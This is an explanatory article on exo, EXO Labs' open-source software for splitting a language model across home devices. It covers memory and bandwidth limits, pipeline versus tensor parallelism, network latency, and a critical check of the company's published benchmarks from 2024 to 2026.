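# exo: open-source software for running one AI model across several everyday devices

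## Why a model is split across devices, and what limits its speed

exo is free, open-source software that joins computers on a local network so that together they can run a language model too large for any one of them. Its maker is EXO Labs, a London company that Alex Cheema, its chief executive, and Mohamed Baioumy founded in 2024, according to the notes to a conference session by Khalil, Cheema and colleagues (2026), *State of the Union*. VentureBeat's *You can now run the most powerful open source AI models locally* gives the month as March, and Cheema's aim as to "democratize access to AI". Anyone may download the parameters of an open model, but the larger ones need more memory than most people have in one machine, and exo's answer is to pool the memory of several. On its website EXO Labs tells buyers that memory determines which models fit and that the network affects how well the devices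 work together. Most of what exo can and cannot do follows from those two constraints.

### How much memory a model needs

A language model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. Their total size is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes, according to Mistral's *Concept Deep Dive*. Developers usually publish models at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, a form of quantization, cuts that to 35 GB. Mistral says most models start to degrade badly just below 4 bits, so there is little room to shrink them further this way.

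The 35 GB is a minimum. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), models of 70 and 72 billion parameters peaked at 41 to 43 GB of memory at 4 bits, compared with 142 to 146 GB at 16 bits. Long conversations need still more memory for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results that the software stores for every token (a word or part of a word) to avoid recomputing them. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the cache holds two lists of 1,024 numbers per token in each of the model's 80 layers, which at 2 bytes a number comes to about 0.33 MB per token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the totals as 1.3 GB for 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000, the latter being larger than the 4-bit model itself.

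Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 GB of memory. Its owner can compress the model to less than 4 bits per weight, or keep part of it in the computer's main memory and fetch it over a much slower internal connection. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) found that using main memory this way reduced speed by over 90%. Using the disk is even slower. *Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten seconds per token for a 14-billion-parameter model on a Mac laptop with 8 GB. Apple's chips avoid part of the problem through unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share. A Mac Studio can have up to 512 GB of it, but *Towards Training Private LLMs* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a machine costs about $10,000. Someone who already owns two or three smaller computers may have enough memory in total, but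 not enough in any one of them to hold the model.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The model's parameters are arranged in layers. The software turns each token into a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies that list by its own parameters to produce a new list of the same length, which goes to the next layer. After the last layer, the software picks the next token. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and the length of the list is the model's width. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers and a width of 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and 80 layers and a width of 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

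A request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the KV cache. The length of this phase sets the time to first token. Then, in decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because it needs each token before it can start on the next.

The two phases strain different parts of the machine. To write one token, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) has to bring every parameter from memory to the processor, and it does only two arithmetic operations with each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses this as a maximum of two times, since a processor can read and calculate at once. For a single user with a short context:

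time per token = the larger of (bytes of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of parameters ÷ operations per second)

On ordinary hardware the first term is far larger, so tokens per second cannot exceed memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. A Mac with 819 GB/s of bandwidth can generate at most about 23 tokens per second with a 35 GB model, however good its software. During prefill, the device uses each parameter it reads from memory for thousands of prompt tokens at once, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck instead.

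EXO Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* gives timings that can be used to check the formula. The company ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits (16 GB of parameters) with a prompt of 8,192 tokens on two machines, Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, and a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip. The DGX Spark computes faster, at about 100 trillion operations per second compared with about 26 trillion, but the Mac Studio reads memory faster, at 819 GB/s compared with 273 GB/s. The calculated figures below use the formula and leave out the KV cache and the extra arithmetic that long prompts require.

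| | DGX Spark | Mac Studio, M3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, calculated | 1.3 s | 5.0 s |
| Prefill, measured | 1.47 s | 5.57 s |
| Decode, ceiling | 17 tokens/s | 51 tokens/s |
| Decode, measured | 11 tokens/s | 38 tokens/s |

The prefill estimates are within about 12% of the measurements. Decode reached two thirds to three quarters of the ceiling. The machine with a quarter of the computing power generated text more than three times as fast.

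A mixture-of-experts model's speed depends less on its size than a dense model's does. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. Nobody can know in advance which ones, so all of them have to stay in memory. DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. At 4 bits it needs about 336 GB of memory but reads only about 18.5 GB per token, roughly half of what a dense 70-billion-parameter model reads. That suits a machine, or a group of machines, with a lot of memory and moderate bandwidth. In EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster*, DeepSeek V3 generated text faster than Llama 70B on the same eight Macs. The advantage shrinks when many people share the cluster, because different requests use different experts. By Erdil's formula, which assumes that experts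 are chosen at random, eight simultaneous requests to a model that uses a quarter of its experts per token will use about 90% of them.

EXO Labs also argues in the same post that Apple's chips suit single-user work better than Nvidia's because they have more memory bandwidth relative to their computing power. That ratio seems to be the wrong measure, since a higher one only means that less of the processor sits idle. The RTX 4090 in the company's comparison has a bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s, while Apple's M4 Max has 546 GB/s, so the 4090 should still generate text faster with any model that fits in its memory. The stronger argument for Macs is memory capacity, since the 4090 has only 24 GB.

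### Two ways to divide the work

EXO Labs' *Transparent Benchmarks* uses the example of a nine-layer model split across three computers. Under pipeline parallelism, the first computer holds layers 1 to 3, the second holds 4 to 6, and the third holds 7 to 9. Each computer is a node in the cluster, and its part of the model is a shard. A token's activations pass through the first shard, then over the network to the second, and over the network again to the third, where the last node produces the next token.

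Tensor parallelism instead splits every layer across the nodes, so that they all work on the same layer at the same time. Suppose a tiny layer has to multiply the activations (5, 6) by its parameters to get two outputs, 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39. One node can hold the parameters 1 and 3 and compute 5 and 15, while another holds 2 and 4 and computes 12 and 24. Adding the two nodes' results gives 17 and 39. The nodes have to do this addition over the network in every layer before they can continue.

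A pipeline adds memory but doesn't increase speed for a single user. If two identical machines each hold half of a 35 GB model, each takes half as long to read its share, but the second has to wait for the first. The total time is therefore the same as on one machine with enough memory, plus the network delay. The first machine can't use its idle time to start on the next token, because that token depends on the one still in the pipeline. Prefill has more room for a speedup, since software can cut a long prompt into pieces and send them through the pipeline one after another. Erdil concludes that the only remaining advantage of a pipeline in inference, the running of a finished model, is that it helps the parameters fit in memory. When the alternative is reading them from disk, fitting them in memory also makes the model run much faster.

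Adding a slower device lowers the maximum speed, so it helps only if the model would not fit without it. An M3 Ultra reads 35 GB in about 43 milliseconds, which allows at most 23 tokens per second. Moving 8 GB of that to a MacBook Air, which reads at 102 GB/s, raises the total to 111 milliseconds and lowers the maximum to 9 tokens per second.

In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026) used their own software to measure the effect of splitting a model across two Intel laptops joined by Wi-Fi. Llama 3.1 8B generated 24.5 tokens per second on one laptop and 16.3 when split across both. With two requests at once, the total rose to 29.3, because one laptop could work on the first request while the other worked on the second. EXO Labs found the same pattern in early tests on M4 Macs. A pipeline can therefore increase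 total output for a batch of documents or a group of users, even where it slows each individual request.

Tensor parallelism can speed up a single request because each node reads only its own fraction of every layer, and all the nodes read simultaneously. *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared tensor parallelism with a pipeline on a pair of Mac minis, using a mixture-of-experts model small enough to fit on one. With tensor parallelism, exo generated text 1.30 to 1.37 times as fast on two machines as on one. With a pipeline, the rival program llama.cpp ran at 0.80 to 0.84 times its single-machine speed. Two of the five authors work at EXO Labs, and the programs used different kinds of network connection, so the gap can't be attributed to the methods alone, but the speedup and slowdown are both in the direction theory predicts. exo began with only pipelines and its 2026 version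 offers both methods, as *Cascadia* (2026), a paper on a competing design, notes.

### What crosses the network

The messages that devices send each other during decode are small. The activations for one token take up the model's width times the bytes per number, which for Llama 3 8B is 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 8 KB. A wired home connection of 1 gigabit per second transmits that in about 65 microseconds. Llama 3 70B is twice as wide, so sending its activations takes about 131 microseconds.

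Those figures concern bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before even a very short message arrives, and during decode it usually adds more time than limited bandwidth does. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam sent their activations at 4 bytes per number, or 16 KB per message, and calculated that transmission took under 0.2 milliseconds. The round trip over Wi-Fi took 6.5 milliseconds. Halving the message to 8 KB did not improve the speed. More bandwidth would have helped them little, but replacing Wi-Fi with a cable would have cut the round trip to below a millisecond.

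A pipeline incurs this delay only once per boundary between nodes for each token, which is why Li and colleagues consider it the better choice for homes with Wi-Fi. Tensor parallelism incurs it in every layer, typically twice. For example, a Mac mini with an M4 Pro chip reads memory at 273 GB/s, so it needs 128 milliseconds per token to read the parameters of a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Two of these machines sharing every layer need 64 milliseconds, but they must also combine their results 160 times, so the split saves time only if each exchange takes less than 0.4 milliseconds. Over Wi-Fi, at about 3 milliseconds each way, the exchanges would add half a second to every token. Wired Ethernet is near the 0.4-millisecond limit. Huang and colleagues measured about 10 microseconds for small messages between Macs over RDMA, a direct path into another computer's memory. At that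 speed, all 160 exchanges take under 2 milliseconds.

Bandwidth matters more during prefill, because the activations of all the prompt's tokens have to cross the network. A prompt of 8,192 tokens produces 8,192 × 8 KB, about 67 MB, at each boundary between devices in a Llama 3 8B pipeline. Sending that takes 0.54 seconds at 1 gigabit per second and 0.054 seconds at 10 gigabits. The slower transfer adds noticeably to the 1.47 seconds that the DGX Spark needed to process a prompt of that length. With tensor parallelism on two machines, each node would send 67 MB twice in each of the 32 layers, or 4.3 GB in all. The network transfer alone would take 34 seconds on the 1-gigabit link.

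## The first version, 2024 to early 2025: phones, laptops and Macs in a ring

EXO Labs released exo in July 2024 under the GNU General Public License, which permits commercial use if the user keeps the source code available. Cheema told VentureBeat that the idea came from machine learning research that ran too slowly on an old MacBook. Cheema and some friends had other devices, and Cheema wondered whether the devices could share the work.

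On 15 July one of the developers posted a video of Llama 3 70B running on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, an iPad Pro, a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, two MacBook Pros and two Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards. The video showed that exo could run one model across very different machines. Tom's Hardware's *New software lets you run a private AI cluster at home* covered the demonstration but didn't give its speed. One reader asked for it in the comments, and another reported 3.3 tokens per second for the same model on a single desktop PC with an AMD graphics card. The 4-bit version of the model needs a little over 40 GB, and the two 4090s have 48 GB between them. If the developers used that version, the two cards could have held it without the other five devices.

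### Finding other devices and dividing the model

The user installed exo on each device and started it with the same command. Each copy then searched for the others, usually by broadcasting a short message to every machine on the local network over UDP, an internet protocol that sends messages without first setting up a connection. Any device that received the message could then find the sender and connect to it. Broadcasts don't normally leave the local network, so exo also worked with Tailscale, a service that joins devices in different places into one private network, and had a manual mode for users who preferred to list the devices themselves. Ecosyste.ms' *exo*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, preserves the project's README, or introductory page, from spring 2025. EXO Labs also listed discovery by radio and Bluetooth there as unfinished.

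Tailscale made distant devices reachable but couldn't make them respond quickly. In July 2024, a reader of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suggested pooling volunteers' computers over the internet. Cheema replied that latency "will kill you", so exo was starting with local networks.

Connected nodes exchanged data through gRPC, an open-source system that lets a program on one computer call functions on another. Many distributed programs have a master node that hands out work to the rest. exo had none, and EXO Labs advertised this as "device equality". Any node could work out the division of the model for itself, because the default rule needed only a list of the devices and the memory of each:

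layers on a device = total layers × (memory of that device ÷ memory of all devices)

EXO Labs called this method "ring memory weighted partitioning". If a 32-layer model is split across three devices with 16, 8 and 8 GB of memory, the first device has half of the total memory and gets 16 layers, and the others get 8 each. When a prompt arrives, the first device runs layers 1 to 16 and sends the activations to the second, which runs layers 17 to 24 and sends its results to the third. The third runs layers 25 to 32, picks the next token and sends it back to the first device to start the next round, so the path forms a ring. Each device keeps the KV cache for its own layers, so in later rounds the devices only have to send the newest token's data.

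The rule took no account of how fast each device was, so adding a slow device could reduce the cluster's total throughput. In the README of early 2025, EXO Labs acknowledged that weaker devices slow down individual requests, but said that they "will increase the overall throughput of the cluster". Suppose two devices have equal memory, so each gets half of the layers, and the model would fit on the faster one alone. If the slower device takes more than twice as long per layer, its half takes longer than the faster device would need for the whole model. Requests then queue behind the slower device, and the pair produces less than the faster device would alone.

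Li and colleagues, who developed the competing program prima.cpp, tested exo on home Wi-Fi with an M1 Mac (8 GB), a laptop with an RTX 3070 graphics card (8 GB) and a desktop with an RTX 2080 Ti (11 GB). They ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The formula gives the two 8 GB devices 9.5 layers each and the desktop 13, and exo assigned 9, 10 and 13. The cluster took 263 milliseconds per token. The desktop's graphics card could hold the entire model, and llama.cpp took 15 milliseconds per token on the desktop alone.

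Li and colleagues blame the slowdown on the layers exo gave to the Mac, whose graphics processor is much slower than the 2080 Ti, but another of their measurements suggests that this was a minor cause. When they built exo's rule into their own program, it took 78 milliseconds per token. The comparison is rough because their variant counted free memory instead of total memory and was meant for a cluster that also included a phone, but the rule seems to account for about a quarter of the time exo lost. The rest presumably came from other parts of the software.

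Counting total memory also caused a problem, because people use their computers for other things. The Mac in this test had 8 GB, of which only 2.4 GB was free. EXO Labs also counted total memory in its advice to users. According to the README, Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits needs 16 GB, so it could run on two 8 GB MacBook Airs, or on two 4 GB Raspberry Pi 400s and an 8 GB Mac mini. Each set has exactly 16 GB in total, which leaves no memory for the operating systems or the KV cache.

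### Two backends and one familiar interface

exo left the arithmetic on each node to an existing library, its backend. On Macs this was MLX, Apple's open-source machine-learning library for its own chips. Elsewhere it was tinygrad, a small open-source library that runs on many makes of hardware, including Nvidia graphics cards under Linux and ordinary processors. Activations are only lists of numbers, so in principle one node can compute its layers with MLX and pass the result to a node that uses tinygrad.

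It took EXO Labs some time to get that working. In a README from later in 2024, EXO Labs told owners of a mixed cluster to switch the Mac to tinygrad by hand, which meant giving up the library made for its chip. By early 2025 the two backends could work together, and each machine picked its own. EXO Labs listed Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and LLaVA, a model that can also read images, but mentioned a tinygrad version only for Llama. Backends based on PyTorch and llama.cpp, two widely used alternatives, remained unfinished. *Cascadia* notes that the 2026 version has a narrower range of hardware, focusing on Apple's chips and on Linux machines, where it uses only the main processor.

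Users could type questions into a chat page, which EXO Labs adapted from the tinygrad project, or connect their own programs through an API. Programs written for ChatGPT send OpenAI's servers a model name, a list of messages and a few settings in a fixed format, and exo accepted the same format on the user's own machine. A developer could therefore move an existing program to exo by changing the address it sent requests to and naming a model that exo supported.

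At first this worked only on the last node in the ring, which produces the tokens, according to EXO Labs' README of late July 2024. Users therefore had to know which device was last, even though the devices were supposed to be equal. Later READMEs omit this restriction.

### "Pretty much any device"

In that July README, EXO Labs told readers to forget expensive Nvidia hardware and combine "iPhone, iPad, Android, Mac, Linux, pretty much any device". A reader on Hacker News noticed that exo required MLX and asked whether anyone had tested it on anything other than the author's MacBook. Cheema answered that exo supported every device that tinygrad did, but the team had "mostly been testing on MacBooks and Mac Minis". The separate iPhone version, written in Apple's programming language Swift, was out of date and broken because the main Python code was changing too fast, with more than 20 updates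 in the previous day.

Another user reported that two days earlier the program had tried to load MLX on every machine and had stopped with an error on those that couldn't run it. The same user complained that the developers were advertising iPhone and Android support based on a video while withholding some of the code. Cheema said that the attention had come sooner than expected and that the software was still experimental. He promised that within three months exo would be as simple to run as Dropbox.

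A third user had connected two MacBook Pros, one with 64 GB and one with 128 GB, and found the speed the same as with one. Someone else called the result "hilariously bad", and Cheema asked for a bug report. But a pipeline can't speed up a single request, so the design was working about as well as it could, though a newcomer wouldn't have expected that from the slogan about one powerful GPU.

exo never fully delivered phone support in this period. In July 2024, EXO Labs withheld the iPhone version, saying that releasing buggy code would only bring complaints, and offered it to people who wrote to Cheema with a reason for wanting it. The README still carried this notice in spring 2025, below a slogan that still listed the iPhone first. In a test by Li and colleagues, an Android phone from Huawei could not join the cluster because exo required root access, a level of control that phone owners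 don't normally have.

Despite this, exo was popular. By May 2025 more than 28,000 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, according to Ecosyste.ms. The project also had 397 open issues, which are bug reports and requests that nobody has closed.

### Early speed claims

Several speeds that circulated in 2024 were higher than memory bandwidth allows. The limits below are calculated for a single user. Because exo used a pipeline, a cluster of identical machines has the same limit as one of them.

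In August 2024 a Chinese blogger ran Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, on three Mac Studios and described the experience in *三台Mac Studio等于4块H100?* ("Do three Mac Studios equal four H100s?", 2024), referring to Nvidia's data-centre cards. No ready-made 4-bit version was available, so the blogger spent more than half a day downloading the full model, then compressed it with MLX, copied it to each machine and edited exo's code to load it. Runs on two machines kept failing, but runs on three were stable. The model ran at 4 tokens per second at first and 7.3 after some work on the network.

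At 4 bits this model is about 202 GB. Even the M3 Ultra, a later and faster Mac Studio chip, could read that only four times per second. The first figure is therefore at the limit and the second is far above it. The blogger also measured 7.3 tokens per second on four H100s with a different program, and suspected that the two programs calculated speed differently.

EXO Labs' own early figures have similar problems. In November 2024 VentureBeat reported that the company had run the same 405-billion-parameter model on two M3 MacBook Pros at more than 5 tokens per second. At 4 bits, even the newer M4 Max could reach at most 2.7 tokens per second. Either the M3 laptops used a much more compressed model or handled several requests at once, or the figure is wrong.

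Another demonstration that month used four Mac minis with M4 Pro chips, linked by Thunderbolt 5 cables. heise online's *Local AI* reports that Cheema got 8 tokens per second on Nemotron 70B, Nvidia's version of Llama 70B. This is just above the limit of 7.8 tokens per second that the chip's memory bandwidth, 273 GB/s according to Apple (2024), sets for a 4-bit version of this model. Cheema said exact benchmarks would follow soon.

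VentureBeat also reported 18 tokens per second on a smaller model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder, using four basic Mac minis and a MacBook Pro that together cost about $5,000. Without knowing each machine's memory, we can't tell how exo divided the layers or what limited the speed.

### The "12 days of EXO" benchmarks

Around the end of 2024, EXO Labs began publishing measurements in a series of posts called "12 days of EXO". In the first, it ran Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to fit easily on one machine, on one, two and three Macs with M4 Pro chips and 24 GB of memory each. The time per token below is calculated from the speed for one request.

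| Macs | One request, tokens/s | Time per token | Several requests, total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 20.3 ms | 49.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.5 ms | 95.7 |
| 3 | 39.7 | 25.2 ms | 108.8 |

Each additional Mac added 2 to 3 milliseconds per token, which reduced the speed of such a small model by a fifth. A large model takes longer to compute each token, so the same delay would reduce its speed by a smaller fraction.

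With several requests, the second Mac nearly doubled the total output, but the third added only 13 tokens per second. EXO Labs said that three machines should in theory produce three times the output of one, and that much work remained to get there. A single Mac can also produce more by batching, which means reading each parameter once and using it for several requests. One Mac's output was the same with one request as with several, which suggests that exo didn't do this. According to Tom's Hardware, EXO Labs was offering outside programmers bounties in July 2024 for features that included batching. Three Macs would probably have had a smaller advantage over a single Mac with batching than the 2.2 times in the table.

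All of these Macs were identical, so the benchmarks did not test the mix of different devices that exo's slogan was about. EXO Labs wrote that mixed hardware would need a more sophisticated scheduler, the part of the software that decides which device does what and when.

In the second post, EXO Labs moved to models that are hard to run at home, using eight M4 Pro Mac minis with 64 GB of memory each (512 GB in total). The limits in this table are again calculated, this time for 4-bit models on a single M4 Pro.

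| Model | Read per token | Limit, calculated | Measured | Share of limit | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 671B | 18.5 GB | 14.8 tokens/s | 5.37 tokens/s | 36% | 2.9 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 GB | 7.8 tokens/s | 3.89 tokens/s | 50% | 3.1 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 202.5 GB | 1.35 tokens/s | 0.88 tokens/s | 65% | 29.7 s |

These speeds are all within the limit. Llama 3.3 70B ran at half the speed Cheema had reported about a month earlier for a model of the same size on half as many Mac minis. EXO Labs didn't explain the difference.

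The network delay from the first post accounts for little of the shortfall. At 2 to 3 milliseconds for each of the seven added machines, it adds about 20 milliseconds per token. Llama 70B took 257 milliseconds per token, while reading its parameters should take 128. A single Mac typically reaches only two thirds to three quarters of its limit, but allowing for that would still leave roughly 65 to 85 milliseconds per token to explain, including the network delay. A fixed delay of a little under a tenth of a second per token would fit all three results fairly well. It would also explain why DeepSeek V3, which reads the least per token, fell furthest below its limit. EXO Labs published no breakdown that could confirm this.

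For Llama 70B, the cluster was probably slower than a single Mac mini. One with 64 GB of memory can hold the 4-bit version and, at the usual efficiency, would generate 5 to 6 tokens per second, more than all eight generated together. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 405B were too large for any single Mac at the time, since the largest had 192 GB of memory. On the cluster, DeepSeek V3 could write a 300-token answer in about a minute, which is slow but usable. Llama 405B would have taken half a minute to start and then almost six minutes to write the answer.

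### Raspberry Pis

By early 2025 EXO Labs had added the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to the devices in its slogan. Jeff Geerling, a blogger who builds and tests clusters of small computers, tested that claim in September 2025 on a cluster of ten Raspberry Pi modules with 16 GB each, which cost about $3,000. He had already tried a cluster of four desktop boards from Framework and concluded, in *I clustered four Framework Mainboards to test huge LLMs*, that the tools for AI clustering "aren't ready for prime time".

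In *I regret building this $3000 Pi AI cluster*, Geerling (2025) reports that a single Raspberry Pi ran Llama 3.2 3B at about 6 tokens per second. exo had trouble running a 3-billion-parameter model on even two or three Pis, and Geerling gave up on it without finding the cause. The hardware was weak, with memory bandwidth of about 10 GB/s and no usable graphics acceleration, but two other programs ran a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. llama.cpp generated 0.28 tokens per second, which is about the limit for a pipeline that has to read 40 GB at 10 GB/s for each token. distributed-llama, which uses tensor parallelism, reached 0.85 tokens per second on eight Pis, although its output was sometimes gibberish.

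## The rewrite of 2025: exo 1.0 and direct memory links between Macs

When Geerling tested exo on Raspberry Pis in September 2025, EXO Labs' latest published version was 0.0.15-alpha, which dated from March according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Nvidia DGX Spark systems fused with M3 Ultra Mac Studio*. The company was rewriting the program in private, and released the result as exo 1.0 on 18 December 2025. It keeps the old code on GitHub in an archive called ex-exo.

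The new version also has a different licence, the Apache License 2.0. Unlike the GNU General Public License, it lets a company build exo into a product and keep its own changes secret.

Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, welcomed the open licence but complained that the developers "went AWOL for a while" and had worked in secrecy. Geerling still had "trust issues" with exo as a result, and guessed that the developers had been secretive because they were working closely with Apple. This is plausible because the main new feature depends on a function Apple had only just added to macOS. Apple also lent Geerling the four Mac Studios for the test.

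### Reading the prompt on one machine and writing the answer on another

In October 2025 EXO Labs previewed exo 1.0 using a DGX Spark and an M3 Ultra Mac Studio together. The DGX Spark, which was faster at prefill, processed the prompt and sent the KV cache over the network to the Mac Studio. The Mac Studio, which was faster at decode, then generated the answer.

This differs from how exo first used a cluster. Each machine runs every layer, so each needs enough memory for the whole model. The method can speed up a model that already fits on each machine, but it doesn't let them run a larger one.

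If the DGX Spark finished the whole prompt before sending anything, the transfer would add to the wait for the first token. Instead, it sends each layer's part of the cache while it is still calculating. The network then adds almost no delay, provided that a layer takes longer to calculate than its cache takes to send. The sending time grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. The arithmetic for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others, grows with the square of the length, so a long enough prompt should always meet the condition. EXO Labs puts the minimum at:

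prompt length in tokens > 10,000 × q ÷ K

The 10,000 is the DGX Spark's 100 trillion operations per second divided by the network link's 10 billion bits per second. Here q is the number of bits per cached value, and K relates the arithmetic in a layer to the number of values the layer adds to the cache. For Llama 3 8B, K is 8, so with 8-bit values the prompt has to exceed 10,000 × 8 ÷ 8 = 10,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B has a K of 16, which halves the minimum to 5,000, while the older Llama 2 7B has a K of 2 and needs 40,000.

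EXO Labs tested Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 32 tokens.

| | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 1.47 s | 2.87 s | 4.34 s |
| Mac Studio | 5.57 s | 0.85 s | 6.42 s |
| Both | 1.47 s | 0.85 s | 2.32 s |

The pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac Studio alone, although the figure in the post's title is 4 times. The DGX Spark alone was 1.5 times as fast as the Mac Studio. The post's table lists a speedup of 1.9 for the DGX Spark, but that is the pair's speedup over the DGX Spark alone.

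The total for the pair leaves no time for the transfer, even though the prompt was shorter than the formula's 10,000-token threshold. EXO Labs may have added up figures from separate runs, but the formula also seems too strict. Its values of K match a count of only the attention arithmetic. At this prompt length, multiplying the activations by the layer's parameters takes roughly three times as many operations as attention does. The measured prefill time works out to 46 milliseconds per layer, and sending a layer's cache at 8 bits would take about 13 milliseconds, so the transfer could easily have fitted within the prefill time.

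The very short answer favours the pair, because the DGX Spark does not speed up decode. At the same speeds, a 300-token answer would take the pair 9.4 seconds and the Mac Studio alone 13.5, which reduces the pair's advantage to 1.4 times.

EXO Labs wrote that exo 1.0 did all of this automatically, but the feature doesn't appear to have reached the public version. *I Plugged a DGX Spark and Mac Together... and Didn’t Expect This* (Ziskind, 2026) reported in May that the company had never released it. The feature is also absent from EXO Labs' *EXO v1.0.69 Release Notes* (2026), *EXO v1.0.70 Release Notes* and *EXO v1.0.71 Release Notes*, which cover March and April 2026, and from the September README. The DGX Spark runs Linux, where the public exo can't use a graphics processor. EXO Labs' website nevertheless shows a cluster with DGX Sparks beside Mac Studios.

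Ziskind, who tests hardware on YouTube, got the method working from code that outside developers had submitted and EXO Labs had not yet accepted. Installing it took several days, even with an AI coding agent doing the work. Over a 2.5-gigabit-per-second network adapter, sending the cache for a prompt of 25,000 tokens took 25 seconds. Ziskind then switched to a 50-gigabit card, which added only about 18 milliseconds in a test with Llama 3.1 8B.

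That test showed little benefit because the DGX Spark read a 4,096-token prompt only 12% faster than the Mac Studio. The Spark read 1,585 tokens per second, while EXO Labs' timing implies about 5,600, so the software on Ziskind's machine probably left most of its computing power unused. Pairing the machines helped more with the larger Qwen 2.5 32B. The Mac Studio alone read the prompt at 356 tokens per second and the pair at 792, which cut the wait from 11.5 seconds to 5.2. But the pair wrote its answer at 23 tokens per second against the Mac Studio's 29, which Ziskind attributes to loading the cache received from the other machine. At those speeds, the Mac Studio alone would finish first for answers longer than about 700 tokens.

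Ziskind also reports 23 tokens per second for the DGX Spark alone, using the 16-bit version of the same model. That can't be right for ordinary decoding, since the machine can read 64 GB of parameters only about four times per second. Ziskind advised buying a single RTX Pro 6000, a workstation graphics card from Nvidia, instead of the two machines.

### Why tensor parallelism needs RDMA

Tensor parallelism over RDMA did reach users in December. Macs could already exchange data through a Thunderbolt cable, but *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) explains that the connection behaved like a faster Ethernet cable. Each message still had to pass through the usual network software and hardware. With macOS 26.2, Apple added RDMA over Thunderbolt 5, which lets one Mac read and write another's memory directly. Geerling reports that this cut the delay from 300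 microseconds to under 50.

A pipeline sends too few messages to benefit much from lower latency. Tensor parallelism needs about 160 exchanges per token for an 80-layer model. If the devices do no other work during those exchanges, they add an estimated 48 milliseconds per token at 300 microseconds each, or 8 milliseconds at 50 microseconds each.

The next table gives that estimate for a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on Mac Studios with M3 Ultra chips. The estimate includes only the time to read the parameters and the delay of the exchanges, and an exchange among four machines is assumed to take no longer than one between two.

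| Mac Studios | Reading parameters | Total at 300 µs per exchange | Total at 50 µs per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 ms | 43 ms | 43 ms |
| 2 | 21 ms | 69 ms | 29 ms |
| 4 | 11 ms | 59 ms | 19 ms |

With the old delay, two or four machines would generate text more slowly than one. With a delay of 50 microseconds, two would be about 1.5 times as fast as one, and four about 2.3 times. A mixture-of-experts model reads fewer parameters per token, so for a given number of layers, the same delay takes up a larger share of the time spent on each token.

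EXO Labs advertises speedups of up to 1.8 times on two machines and 3.2 times on four. For the model in the table, both would require exchanges of about 15 microseconds. That seems achievable, since leman passes on user reports of 5 to 9 microseconds in the forum thread *macOS 26.2 adds Infiniband over Thunderbolt support*, and Huang and colleagues measured about 10. EXO Labs also claims a 99% reduction in delay, which would cut Geerling's 300 microseconds to 3, lower than any of these figures.

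exo leaves the exchanges themselves to MLX, which in turn uses JACCL, a communication library for fast links between Macs, as Apple explains in a video for developers. One of JACCL's functions adds up the partial results from all the machines. A mistake there affects the whole answer, and in April 2026 EXO Labs fixed a fault in which this function corrupted the model's output.

MLX can also split a model without exo. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) covers pipeline and tensor parallelism on Mac Studios, and all its measurements come from MLX's benchmark program. Exo adds the software around MLX that finds the machines, chooses how to divide the model and lets other programs use it.

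### From placement to answer

As before, the user starts exo on each machine, and the copies find one another over the network. They now do this with mDNS, the protocol that lets a laptop find a printer on the same network. This sometimes fails. Ziskind's Mac and DGX Spark didn't find each other until Ziskind set the DGX Spark to contact the Mac directly. Since March 2026, users have been able to enter the addresses of other nodes manually. They can also name a cluster to keep it separate from other exo clusters on the same network.

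Unlike the first version, exo 1.0 has a master node. In the same March release, EXO Labs fixed a fault that could freeze a node while the cluster was choosing a new master, so the role can evidently pass between machines. According to EXO Labs' README of September 2026, a machine can also coordinate the cluster without running any part of the model. EXO Labs suggests this for computers with a good network connection but a weak graphics processor.

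The old default rule divided the layers by memory alone. exo 1.0 also accounts for the delay and bandwidth of each link, and it lets the user choose among placements. A placement specifies which nodes take part, how they divide the model and how they communicate. They can divide it by pipeline or tensor parallelism, and communicate through MLX's ring method, which works over ordinary network connections, or JACCL, which needs RDMA.

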